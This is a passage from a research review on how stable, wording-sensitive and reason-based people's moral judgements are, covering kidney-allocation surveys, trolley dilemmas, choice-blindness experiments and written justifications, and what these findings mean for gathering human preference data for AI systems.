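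On the easy pairs, stability was about 99% in both studies. On the second study's hard pairs it was 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9%. Only one of the first study's supposedly hard pairs divided people much, and stability on that pair was 89.7%. People therefore departed from their own usual answer about 10% to 14% of the time on controversial cases, although the paper's abstract says 10% to 18%. On each hard pair in the second study, between 15 and 23 of the 52 participants always gave the same answer, while a few split their answers almost evenly. Only five participants were fully consistent on all six pairs.

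Carelessness does not seem to explain the unstable answers. A window in the second study asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. Excluding answers that took under nine seconds did not raise stability either. On the hard pairs, people took longer over answers that broke with their usual choice, such as 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair. The number of differences between the patients did not explain much, since the patients in one easy pair differed on all five features, as they did in the hard pairs.

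Participants wavered more when they saw the two patients as closely matched. Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each person's choices how much weight that person gave each feature, and used the weights to score both patients. The smaller the gap between the scores, the less stable the answer (on the hard pairs, gap and stability had a correlation of 0.43). This is awkward for anyone modelling a person's judgement, because close calls best reveal where the person draws the line.

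*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, found similar results. It analysed the 404 of its 1,410 participants who had completed at least three sessions. Instability averaged 6% to 20% and was lowest for pairs in which seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Both studies lost many participants. People who return for repeated sessions are probably more conscientious than the average online worker, so answers in a one-off survey may be less stable than these.

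Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and checked how often the models predicted the same choice. In their second study, models of one person's different sessions agreed 80% of the time, and models of different people agreed 73% of the time. These figures understate how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because each model in the comparison between people was trained on all of a person's sessions, while each model in the comparison within a person was trained on only one, and a model with less data makes more mistakes. The researchers also simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule, and even their single-session models agreed only 89% of the time. The gap between 80% and 89% is therefore the fairer measure of how much real people shifted.

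### Whether people had changed their minds

It is reasonable for people to change an answer after thinking again. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) looked for signs of such rethinking. In the study, 288 people on Prolific, nearly all of them British, judged six dilemmas in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five. They rated each on a scale from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). Six to eight days later, they rated the same dilemmas again with the characters' names changed. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint. The rate of these reversals ranged from 8%, for a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs, to 20%, for a visitor to a chemical plant who could divert poisonous gas from five workers to one. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, which is more than a small adjustment around the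 middle.

After another week, 241 of the participants judged the dilemmas a third time. The odds of a reversal were about five times as high where the person had already reversed once, whereas answers changed for a reason should mostly have lasted. People who scored well on tests of open-minded or reflective thinking were not clearly more likely to change. When asked directly, 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them outside the study had changed their mind about at least one. Those people accounted for only about 19% of the first round of reversals.

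None of these tests is decisive. The direct question covered only thinking done outside the study, so it missed anyone who reconsidered while rereading a dilemma, and people are often wrong about why they changed their answers. But people who change their minds after careful thought do not usually change back a week later, and such reversals are what one would expect from people who were never sure.

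*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that answers to moral dilemmas were similarly stable to answers on two questionnaires made up largely of general moral statements, even though dilemmas are designed to pull people in two directions and so might be expected to produce less stable answers.

Real change is more plausible in the kidney data. Keswani and colleagues found that their more stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. These participants may have been tired and taking shortcuts, or they may have worked out what mattered to them after considering a hundred patients, in which case their later answers are the ones to use.

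### Whether the noise averages out

A researcher who wants only the view of a crowd may reply that individual wavering cancels out in a large sample. It doesn't quite. Suppose that 60% of people usually favour patient A, that the rest usually favour patient B, and that everyone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time. The share choosing A in a one-off survey is then

0.60 × 0.86 + 0.40 × 0.14 = 0.572

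or about 57%. The direction survives, but A's lead shrinks from 20 points to about 14, because A has more supporters to lose than B does. In general, if people depart from their usual answer with probability d, the lead shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2d. A bigger sample doesn't help, since it only measures the 57% more precisely.

Asking twice does help. Two answers from one such person conflict when exactly one of them is a departure, which happens with probability 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or about 24%. A researcher who observes that rate can work back to the 14%, and from there to the original 60%. By the same arithmetic, and leaving aside midpoint answers, the 14% reversal rate in the study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong corresponds to people departing from their usual answer about 8% of the time, not 14%.

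A reward modeller can also repeat a scenario to find out whether a 75% majority for reply A reflects a consistent minority who disagree or general wavering. If a quarter of workers always reject A and the rest always pick it, no one will change their answer when asked again. If every worker has a 75% chance of picking A each time, about 37.5% of them will contradict themselves.

These calculations assume that everyone has a usual answer that doesn't change, that everyone departs from it equally often, and that one departure doesn't make another more likely. The kidney studies contradict the assumption of equal rates. If half the people in each camp never depart and the other half do so 28% of the time, the survey still shows 57%, but only 20% of people contradict themselves when asked again. The survey result is distorted more if one camp departs more often than the other. If A's supporters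 depart 21% of the time and B's 3.5%, the average is still 14%, but the survey shows 49% for A, which is no longer a majority. The rates could easily differ in this way when one side has a mild inclination and the other a conviction.

How much the shrinkage matters depends on the use. Mainly the order of Freedman and colleagues' kidney weights counted, so moderate noise would do little harm except between patients with nearly equal weights. In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, one of the hard pairs split 53 to 47. They suggest that unstable answers leave the winner in doubt, which is true, but a sample of 52 people could not have settled so narrow a margin even if everyone had been perfectly consistent.

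A system that must predict one person's choices cannot rely on pooling many people's answers. Keswani and colleagues trained models on individual participants. They compared participants with below-median stability, both in their answers and in the decision rules fitted to their sessions, with those above the median on both. Two kinds of neural network had markedly higher error rates for the less stable group, by 16 percentage points in one case. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since no model can predict random changes in a person's answers. But in three of four tests, the less stable group's errors also increased with time since training, which suggests that their way of deciding had drifted.

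Including the stability of people's preferences in a model may not make its predictions much more accurate. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, added a measure of stability to models of a group's kidney-allocation choices. Accuracy rose from 91.5% to 91.7% with one method on one dataset, and fell from 87.0% to 86.3% with another method on a second dataset.

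### Other words, another order

A framing effect occurs when two descriptions of the same facts produce different answers. An order effect occurs when changing the sequence of questions or options changes the answers. In the best-known framing experiment, published by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1981, respondents chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Of those told that the first programme would save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, compared with 22% of those told that 400 people would die under it. Each respondent saw only one version, but the 50-point gap means that at least half of them would have answered differently had they seen the other.

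Philosophical training apparently doesn't prevent such effects. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite studies in which morally irrelevant influences affect professional philosophers as well as lay people. Survey designers usually deal with order by randomising it, as both kidney studies did. This stops the layout from favouring one patient on average, but an individual's answer can still depend on the layout. Some of the wavering in those studies may therefore be an order effect. The reversals in the sacrificial dilemmas cannot be order effects, because each participant saw the dilemmas in the same order every week.

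Rewording a question often changes its meaning as well as how it sounds. This may explain why support for equal treatment dropped when Bigman and Gray's option mentioned killing, since respondents may have been reacting to a consequence they had overlooked.

*Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes, 2022) shows the difference more clearly. It used surveys to test whether people who disagree about morality can agree on ways to settle their disagreements, such as democracy or debate. The roughly 1,000 US workers in the first survey disagreed strongly about abortion, and many said their view would stay the same even if they changed their minds about whether a fetus is conscious. Yet respondents generally favoured letting society decide policy through such a process.

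In a follow-up, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tested how robust this result was by randomly assigning participants to different versions of the question. Reversing the answer scale, asking how good the result would be instead of whether people agreed with the process, and reminding participants to answer truthfully all made little difference. Agreement fell when the question specified that the process would go against the participant's own view on abortion, that the people deciding had different moral or political views, or that people have flaws. It fell a great deal when the question replaced benevolent human decision-makers with benevolent AIs.

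The versions that lowered agreement mostly changed the facts of the case. Someone who supports a democratic process until she learns it would rule against her on abortion is reacting to the outcome, not the wording. The original question didn't specify an outcome, so she could imagine one she liked. A developer who read the first survey as consent to whatever such a process produces would be relying on what respondents had imagined. Average agreement stayed steady under neutral rewording, which suggests that the group's answers are stable, but because different people saw each version, the averages can't show whether any one person would have answered both the same way.

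### Imagined and real choices

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave 192 students a sacrificial dilemma with live animals. Each student saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. An experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the other cage. No mouse was actually shocked. Another 83 students read a description of the set-up and said what they would do. In this group, 34% said they would not press the button, but only 16% of the students in the laboratory didn't press it.

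Students answering on paper thus seemed about twice as reluctant to harm one mouse to spare five as students in the laboratory. The two groups were different people, and the paper doesn't report random assignment. The laboratory students also thought, on average, that there was a 55% chance the shocks were fake. Most still felt very uncomfortable, and excluding the most sceptical did not change the results.

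All the students had also judged ten written dilemmas about sacrificing people. Their readiness to approve of such sacrifices predicted what they said they would do with imaginary mice but not what they did with real ones, and Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas predict behaviour poorly. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The odds ratios were 2.14 for the imagined choice and 1.35 for the real one, where 1 would mean no relation. Only the larger was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two differ. The published test statistics imply a difference of about 0.9 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Evans (2019) criticised the analysis of this contrast in a commentary. Bostyn and colleagues did report a Bayesian test that favoured no relation in the real case by 5.6 to 1, but only about 30 students had not pressed the button,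 so there were few such choices to predict.

A study of Swiss citizenship votes was much more favourable to surveys. Some Swiss municipalities used to vote on immigrants' citizenship applications by secret ballot, after sending voters a leaflet describing each applicant. Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto (2015) presented invented applicants with the same kinds of features to survey respondents, then compared how each feature affected the survey answers and the real votes. In the best design, with two applicants shown side by side, the estimates were on average within about two percentage points of the real effects. Later researchers rely on this kind of result. *International climate adaptation assistance*, a survey experiment on Swiss aid policy, justifies its method by noting that conjoint designs closely replicate the outcomes of popular votes.

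The Swiss study checked only averages across a population, which can match even when many individuals say one thing and do another, as long as their errors cancel out. The mouse study also tried to predict a single act by a particular person. *Beyond Trolleyology* calls the evidence on predicting moral behaviour from such dilemmas mixed and points out that single observations contain a lot of measurement error.

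That cannot be the whole explanation, because the averages also differed in the mouse study. The other reason is probably how closely each survey resembled the real choice. Swiss voters read a short description of a stranger and marked a ballot in private, which is almost what survey respondents do. The students had live animals in front of them, a countdown and an experimenter in the room. According to *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, theory predicts a wider gap between intention and behaviour when people face high personal risk or have little control over their actions, and written scenarios leave out much of any real situation. By this reasoning, a worker comparing two chatbot replies is close to the voter's position, since reading the replies is most of the real task, while a worker allocating an imaginary kidney is much further from the position of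 a transplant committee.

Later experiments found more of a connection between imagined and real choices. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, participants decided whether two people should receive painful electric shocks or a third person should receive one instead. Their answers to traditional hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what they did. An earlier version, *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024), reports 438 participants and describes the harm as minor but real. *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) put other participants' earnings at stake and found that people's choices were related to the answers they had given to hypothetical trolley questions four to five years earlier. Such answers therefore seem to reflect something lasting, though not enough to predict what a given person would do.

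### The value behind the answer

An answer could be stable, unaffected by wording and consistent with how the person acts, yet not come from the value a researcher reads into it. Psychologists commonly label a choice to sacrifice one person for five "utilitarian" (aiming at the best overall outcome) and a refusal "deontological" (respecting a duty or prohibition). *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* objects that this labelling takes for granted a theory about why people answer as they do. Among students who judged written dilemmas for Bostyn and colleagues, approval of sacrifice correlated about as strongly with psychopathic traits (0.24) as with enjoyment of hard thinking (0.23). Concern for the five and indifference to the one can evidently lead to the same answer.

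Answers can also change while the value behind them stays the same. Participants in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* faced the choice about shocks twice, and about a third of them switched, mostly to spread the harm more fairly. Those who switched would score as inconsistent on a measure of response stability, although a steady concern for fairness may have guided both choices. Boerstler and colleagues make a similar point about indifference. Someone who considers two patients equally deserving may pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without any change in how she decides.

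Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that if values anchored people's moral judgements, people would at least judge the same case the same way twice. This follows only if a single value settles the case. Someone may always care about both how many years a transplant would add and how long a patient has waited, yet waver whenever the two favour different patients. Wavering is concentrated on close calls, which fits this explanation. However, in Rehren's comparison, judgements of general moral statements, which set values against each other less directly, were no more stable than judgements of dilemmas. Conflict between values therefore probably explains only part of the instability.

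Researchers cannot tell from choices alone which explanation is right for a given person. Keswani and colleagues had up to five sessions of 60 choices from each participant and could not distinguish fatigue from a preference that was still forming. They recommend that researchers also ask people for their reasons.

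## What happens when people are asked to justify their answers

Researchers ask people to justify their answers for three different purposes. They may want to learn why people answered as they did, such as why a worker gave the kidney to the 30-year-old. OpenAI used justifications this way when it checked draft amendments to its Model Spec against participants' written reasons. Researchers may also hope that having to explain an answer will make people think harder before giving it. Or they may want to check attention, because someone who hasn't read the scenario should struggle to explain a choice.

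When researchers use a request for justification to change people's answers, they undermine its use as evidence of why people answer as they do without it. Suppose the worker would have picked the younger patient if she had not been asked to explain her choice. Knowing that she must explain it, she decides that choosing by age is hard to defend and gives the kidney to the 70-year-old, who has waited longer. Her explanation may be sincere and accurate, but it explains an answer that the prompt produced. A researcher cannot learn from it why she, or anyone else, would favour the younger patient in a survey without a prompt. Her reasons can help to interpret unprompted answers only if the prompt does not change her answer.

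### Thinking about reasons changes some answers

In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) tested this in three experiments. Each participant read 48 short dilemmas, made up of 12 stories in four versions each, and said whether the action in each dilemma was acceptable. The versions independently varied whether the action would do more good than harm or more harm than good, and whether a moral norm forbade the action because it would directly harm someone or called for it because it would prevent such harm.

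The four versions separate tendencies that a trolley problem mixes together: concern for outcomes, indifference to the norm against killing, and a simple preference for doing something over doing nothing. Ng and colleagues used a model that treats each answer as a sequence of steps. With probability C, the person goes by the consequences. Failing that, with probability N, the person goes by the norm. If neither settles the matter, the person rejects the action with probability I. The chance of approving is then

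P(approve) = C·b + (1 − C)·N·m + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

where b is 1 if the benefits outweigh the costs and 0 if they don't, and m is 1 if the norm calls for the action and 0 if it forbids it.

The researchers told one randomly chosen group to go with its gut reactions and that nobody would have to explain them. They told another group to think of reasons justifying each response and to expect to explain some of them at the end. In the table, the effect size d is the difference between these groups in sensitivity to norms (N), in standard deviations.

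| Participants | N, gut group → reasons group | d | I, gut group → reasons group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 US workers on Mechanical Turk | 0.40 → 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 → 0.44 |
| 249 US students in a laboratory | 0.56 → 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.53 → 0.59 |
| 503 UK workers on Prolific | 0.61 → 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.55 → 0.59 |

Thinking about reasons increased sensitivity to norms in every experiment, but its effect on the preference for inaction varied. It made the Mechanical Turk workers slightly more willing to approve of acting, though chance could explain that difference, and made the students less willing. Neither the Prolific experiment nor the pooled data showed a significant difference in this preference. Sensitivity to consequences rose only among the students, from 0.29 to 0.32.

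The Prolific experiment also had a third group, whose members took a moment to think about their gut reactions before answering. Their sensitivity to norms was 0.59, no higher than in the gut group, and all three groups spent about the same time on the task. So searching for reasons seems to have mattered, not just stopping to think. A researcher using only trolley-type dilemmas would probably have missed the change, since the groups did not differ significantly on them in any of the experiments.

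The shift was small in practical terms. In the pooled data (d = 0.31), people who thought about reasons gave about one more answer in 48 that agreed with the norm. An ordinary justification prompt might have even less effect, because people in the comparison group were told to go with their gut feelings, an instruction few surveys give. Ng and colleagues report that the effect shrank considerably, but did not disappear, when they dropped five possibly flawed stories.

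The experiments don't show why the answers changed. People in the reasons group had to look for reasons and expected to explain themselves to someone, and either could have changed their judgements. Ng and colleagues suggest that they may have thought more deeply about moral rules, or may have moved towards answers that other people approve of. A developer who wants considered judgements would welcome changes that came from deeper thought but want to discount those that came from seeking approval.

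Reasons seem to affect a decision much less when people encounter them after making it. Ng and colleagues cite a series of studies by Matthew Stanley and others in which participants resolved a dilemma and rarely changed their decisions after evaluating reasons for the option they had chosen, the one they had rejected, or both. Justifications are therefore safer evidence when people are asked for them after answering, provided that people can say why they answered as they did.

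### Why stated reasons may be the wrong ones

An experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gives reason to doubt people's explanations of their own choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts how people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences that didn't exist. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving a false explanation. In the kidney surveys, researchers switched the patients' positions on the screen to guard against the same kind of influence, which asking people to justify their answers would not have exposed.

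Moral principles can also guide people who cannot state them. *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) examined three principles: harming by action is worse than harming by omission, harming through physical contact is worse than harming without it, and harm intended as a means is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. The study used 18 pairs of scenarios, and the two scenarios in each pair differed in only one of these respects. In one scenario, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a runaway boxcar so that the man's body will slow it and save five people. In the paired scenario, Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops a man onto that track, where the boxcar hits him.

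The 332 visitors to the researchers' website rated how permissible each act was, and on average their ratings followed all three principles. The researchers then showed people, side by side, pairs of scenarios that they had rated in line with a principle, and asked them to explain the difference in their ratings. An explanation counted as sufficient if it named a factual difference that could account for the ratings, even if it wasn't the one the researchers had intended. By this generous standard, 81% of explanations were sufficient for action and omission, 60% for physical contact and 32% for means and side effects. For the means and side effects pairs, people said they were unsure how to justify their ratings in 22% of cases, and denied that the two scenarios differed morally in 17%.

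A researcher who relied on written reasons would therefore have found the principle about actions and largely missed the one about intentions, even among people whose ratings followed both. The high figure for actions is also weaker evidence than it looks because, as Cushman and colleagues concede, people may have worked out the principle only when asked to explain themselves. Being able to state a principle shows that someone knows it, but not that it produced their judgement.

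Sometimes people offer no reason for a judgement but keep it anyway, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. In the standard scenario, from a study by Jonathan Haidt and others (2000), an adult brother and sister on holiday decide to have sex once, using two forms of contraception. They enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, report that 80% of Haidt's participants at first said this was not OK. Most cited harm, such as psychological distress, and the experimenter answered that nobody had been harmed. After running out of reasons, 68% still said it was not OK. Haidt concluded that people usually make moral judgements by intuition and then reason to defend them.

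In experiments on choice blindness, people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original study, in which participants picked the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and some explained their choice by praising features that only the rejected face had.

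Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale, then to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. By then, a hidden slip of paper had come off the first page, reversing two of the statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to. Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and they often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. People who felt strongly noticed more often, but even when the original answer had been at one end of the scale, people missed 31% of reversals.

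These experiments show that a fluent, specific justification does not prove that the person held the view it defends, but they do not show that ordinary justifications are confabulated. Hall's participants had false information about their own answers, and someone who trusts the sheet in front of her will naturally look for reasons to support the answer it appears to record. In an ordinary survey, the recorded answer is the one she gave, so whatever led her to it may still come to mind when she explains it.

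Explaining an answer can also make people more committed to it. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues gave people false feedback about their political opinions and found lasting shifts towards the opinions they had supposedly expressed. According to 1Cademy's *False Beliefs and Confabulation’s Lasting Effects on Political Attitudes* (2021), a short summary of the two experiments, the shifts persisted after a week and were larger among people who had to argue for the false answer than among those who only had to acknowledge it. In *The malleability of political attitudes* (2020), Strandberg also concludes that confabulated reasoning played an important part in the changes. If the same happens without deception, asking a worker to justify her answer to one scenario may influence her later answers even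 if she doesn't change that one, because she has persuaded herself of a position.

### Evidence that reasons do guide judgement

Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) argued that dumbfounded people do have reasons, which the experimenter wrongly dismisses. *Reasons or rationalizations* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2020) describes how Royzman's team tested this. They asked 53 people whether they could believe that the siblings' relationship would not suffer and that the act would have no bad consequences. They also asked whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even when nobody is harmed. Anyone who doubted that the act was harmless, or who thought such norm-breaking inherently wrong, had a reason to condemn the siblings. Only four dumbfounded people had neither reason. When interviewers pointed out their inconsistencies, two changed their verdict on the siblings and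 one changed her view about norms, leaving only one person who was still dumbfounded and had neither reason.

McHugh and colleagues object that people can accept a reason when someone offers it without having based their judgement on it. In their example, a man decides against a swim because it is too much effort, then agrees when his friend adds that the beach will be crowded. In the largest of their three studies, 502 Mechanical Turk workers judged the siblings, explained their judgement, read counter-arguments and chose between three statements: that there was nothing wrong, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Eighty-eight people (17.5%) chose the last statement.

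The number of those 88 people who truly had no reason depends on the test. If accepting either of Royzman's reasons counts as having one, nine had none. If people must also have mentioned the reason in their own words beforehand, 52 had none. When McHugh and colleagues then required anyone who relied on harm to apply the principle consistently, by also condemning boxing and contact sports, the number rose to 69. These counts range from about 2% to 14% of the sample.

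McHugh and colleagues' best evidence against the lowest figure is that 66 of the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour had also accepted one of the reasons for condemning it, so they plainly did not base their verdict on that reason. The sports test is less convincing. Someone can think a risk of harm counts against an act and still find boxing acceptable, because it has rules or because its benefits outweigh the risk. McHugh and colleagues allow that people may hold narrower principles about harm than the one they tested.

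Stanley and colleagues suggest that people may condemn the couple for taking a risk that happened to turn out well, just as they condemn a drunk driver for risking lives even if he gets home safely. This reason fits the scenario as written. In a version with first cousins, ratings of how likely the act was to cause harm correlated at 0.64 with ratings of how wrong it was. People who were disgusted by the act might have exaggerated its risks, which could also explain the correlation, so Stanley and colleagues ran an experiment. Some participants read about three harms that could have followed but didn't, while others read about three neutral ways events could have gone differently. The first group rated the cousins' behaviour 5.04 on a seven-point scale of wrongness, and the second group rated it 4.57. A story about cannibalism produced a similar gap.

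This shows that people respond to risk when someone points it out, but not that risk was behind the judgements of Haidt's participants. In another of the experiments, judgements of the cousins correlated more strongly with disgust (0.80) than with perceived risk (0.61). But Stanley and colleagues note that people may find a reason about risk hard to put into words. If so, a worker who writes "it's just wrong" may have a good reason but be unable to express it in the text box.

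The most direct support for written reasons comes from a study of cheating at university. In *The centrality of reasoning in moral judgments*, Waltzer, Samuelson and Dahl (2024) asked 60 students to describe and judge a time when they had done something that might count as cheating. They turned these accounts into stories, and another 60 students judged eight stories each and gave reasons. Students often favoured an act because of the effort the student had put in, and often opposed it because it was unfair or broke rules. The researchers then wrote two versions of 16 of the stories, one with a feature favouring the act and one with that feature counting against it. In one story, for example, the instructor either allowed or forbade students to help each other.

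When the features cited as reasons were changed, 98 new students judged the act OK 61% of the time if the feature favoured it and 33% of the time if it counted against it. The features that people cite therefore do influence judgements, at least on average. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because some of the added sentences came close to giving the verdict. One ended by stating that the student was "acting unfairly". Different people gave the reasons and judged the altered stories, so the study cannot show that any particular student based her judgement on the reason she gave.

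The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. The students judged familiar situations whose relevant considerations have everyday names, such as effort, rules and fairness. Cushman's participants did nearly as well as one could ask on actions and omissions, but badly on a distinction that few people outside philosophy ever need to describe. People almost never identify the cause of their judgment when it is something they would never think of as a reason, such as the position of a pair of stockings. A researcher can therefore put more trust in a worker's comment that a chatbot's reply ignored the question than in the worker's account of why one sacrifice seems worse than another. In either case, a worker's failure to mention a consideration is poor evidence that it played no part.

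### Justifications as a check on workers

Even if a written justification reveals nothing about how someone reached an answer, it can show that they read the task. The best evidence for this use comes from research on search engines. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues asked workers to rate how well web pages answered a search query, and required a specific type of written rationale with every rating. The paper reports on more than 10,000 judgements from Mechanical Turk and finds that experienced workers took almost no extra time to supply rationales. A longer follow-up by Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020), concludes that rationales make judgements more reliable and the reasoning behind them more transparent, at minimal extra cost. The team also scaled the design up to about 25,000 judgements in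 *Crowd vs. Expert* (2018).

This success may not carry over to values. A second reader can catch a careless rationale by checking whether the web page supports the rating, but there is no comparable check for the claim that a younger patient deserves a kidney more than an older one. Kutlu and colleagues note that quality becomes harder to enforce as tasks grow more subjective and disagreement may be valid. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) identifies the same difficulty in AI preference data, where annotators differ and there are no ground-truth labels to assess them against.

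Wu's experiment tested whether crowdworkers would notice when they were asked to justify a choice they had not made. Fifty Prolific workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After half of the choices, they had to explain why the selected reply was better, with only that reply on the screen. In four of these cases, the page showed the rejected reply instead. Workers objected to 9% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One worker chose a reply that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, but then praised the rejected reply as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

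The software had blocked pasting and rejected explanations that were too short, too repetitive or not in English. The explanations of swapped replies passed these checks, and they matched the genuine ones in length and in the time they took to write. A company that screens justifications in this way would therefore have accepted people's defences of replies they had just rejected. (Such screening faces the further problem that a chatbot may have written the text.)

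The 91% of missed swaps is not an error rate for preference data, because in normal annotation nobody swaps the replies and the worker's original choice is recorded before she explains it. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the worker explicitly objected, so the missed swaps include cases where people noticed something odd and kept quiet. Some explanations fit the reply the worker had originally chosen, and 40% of participants showed some form of awareness. The workers may also have had little at stake in many of these choices. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, slightly above the 50% that guessing would produce.

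Wu did not compare workers who wrote justifications with workers who didn't, so the experiment can't show whether asking for justifications made anyone choose more carefully. Another check is to repeat questions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often construct preferences on the spot. They looked for inconsistency in two datasets, and when they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The verdicts can therefore depend heavily on whom a company excludes, but this doesn't show that the remaining annotators were right. Such a filter also removes careful people who waver over hard cases.

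Excluding people for poor explanations carries a similar risk. In Cushman's study, dropping every insufficient explanation would have removed two thirds of those about means and side effects but only a fifth of those about actions and omissions, biasing the results towards principles that are easy to articulate. It is safer to reject only text that could not be about the scenario, such as a comment about the patients' jobs when the scenario mentions none. The form should also offer an answer like McHugh's "I can't think of a reason", so that people do not have to invent a reason in order to get paid.

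### When to ask, and what to ask

Asking for reasons before the answer suits researchers who want considered judgements, but those who want to explain the answers people give unprompted have to ask afterwards. In a survey with many scenarios, asking after each answer isn't enough, because a worker who has just explained her first choice expects to explain the next one. From then on, she is in much the same position as Ng's reasons group. Researchers can avoid this by collecting every answer before they mention reasons and then returning to a few of the scenarios, as Cushman and colleagues did when they left justifications to a final block. Because memory fades, they should show the whole scenario again, with all the options and the worker's recorded answer. If people see only the option they chose, they will probably describe its merits and leave out why they preferred it to the alternatives.

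Researchers can test whether asking for reasons changes the answers in a given study by randomly assigning participants to three groups. The first only answers, the second answers and then explains, and the third thinks of reasons before answering. If the second group answers like the first, researchers have some grounds for using its reasons to interpret answers given without explanation. If the third group answers differently from the first, researchers have to decide which answers the AI system should follow, and more data will not settle that.

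Such a comparison needs about 160 people per group, each answering all 48 dilemmas, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size in Ng's pooled data at the usual 5% significance level. With one yes-or-no question per person, it needs about 1,500 people per group to detect a drop in support from 60% to 55%, and about 9,500 to detect a drop from 60% to 58%. If a smaller study finds no difference, that is very weak evidence that there is none. Average support can also stay the same when people change their answers in opposite directions. To detect these changes, a researcher could give everyone the same scenario twice, add the prompt the second time for a random half, and see whether that half switches more often. The other half shows how often people switch without the prompt, which the kidney studies suggest will be well above zero for hard cases.

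Researchers can ask workers what would change their answer, which demands more than asking why because workers must predict their own choices. If a worker says she chose the 30-year-old because he had more years to gain, the researcher can ask whom she would choose if both patients stood to gain the same number, and later show her that pair. If she still picks the younger patient, the years cannot have been her whole reason. If she switches, this gives some support to her explanation, though the researcher must allow for how often she changes her answers anyway.

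A participant might also change her answer to be consistent with the reason she wrote. Waltzer and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting new participants for their altered stories, but this meant they were no longer testing anyone's own reasons. A factorial survey can avoid both problems, because the researcher can compare a worker's reasons with choices she made before anyone asked her to explain them. In the kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues, for example, the patients in four of the 28 pairs differed only in how much they drank. A worker who later wrote that she had based her choices on drinking should have favoured the lighter drinker in those four pairs.

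## Turning written justifications into rubrics, value maps and labels

Suppose someone compares two chatbot replies and writes, "It should say where its numbers come from, and it shouldn't preach at me." A developer can turn this into a weighted rubric criterion, such as "cites sources for its figures". An interviewer can ask her what she looks for when deciding whether to trust someone, and place her answer on a value map beside other people's. A researcher can code the comment, or sort it into a category, such as "honesty". The criterion includes her request for sources but not her reason for wanting them, and the label omits both. Her complaint about preaching is also lost unless someone gives it a separate criterion or label.

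### Criteria that people write themselves

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe in *CoVal* how OpenAI's public input study for the Model Spec also produced a set of rubrics. After ranking the four replies to a prompt, each participant rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to +10. A positive rating meant that a reply should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant that it should avoid doing so, and the size of the rating showed how much the participant cared. Participants could then write and rate their own criteria. No other participant saw these, so each has only its author's rating.

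The rubrics therefore come from the criteria participants wrote, not from their separate explanations of their rankings. This spares researchers from extracting rules from prose, but participants must instead restate their reaction to four particular replies as an instruction that could apply to any reply.

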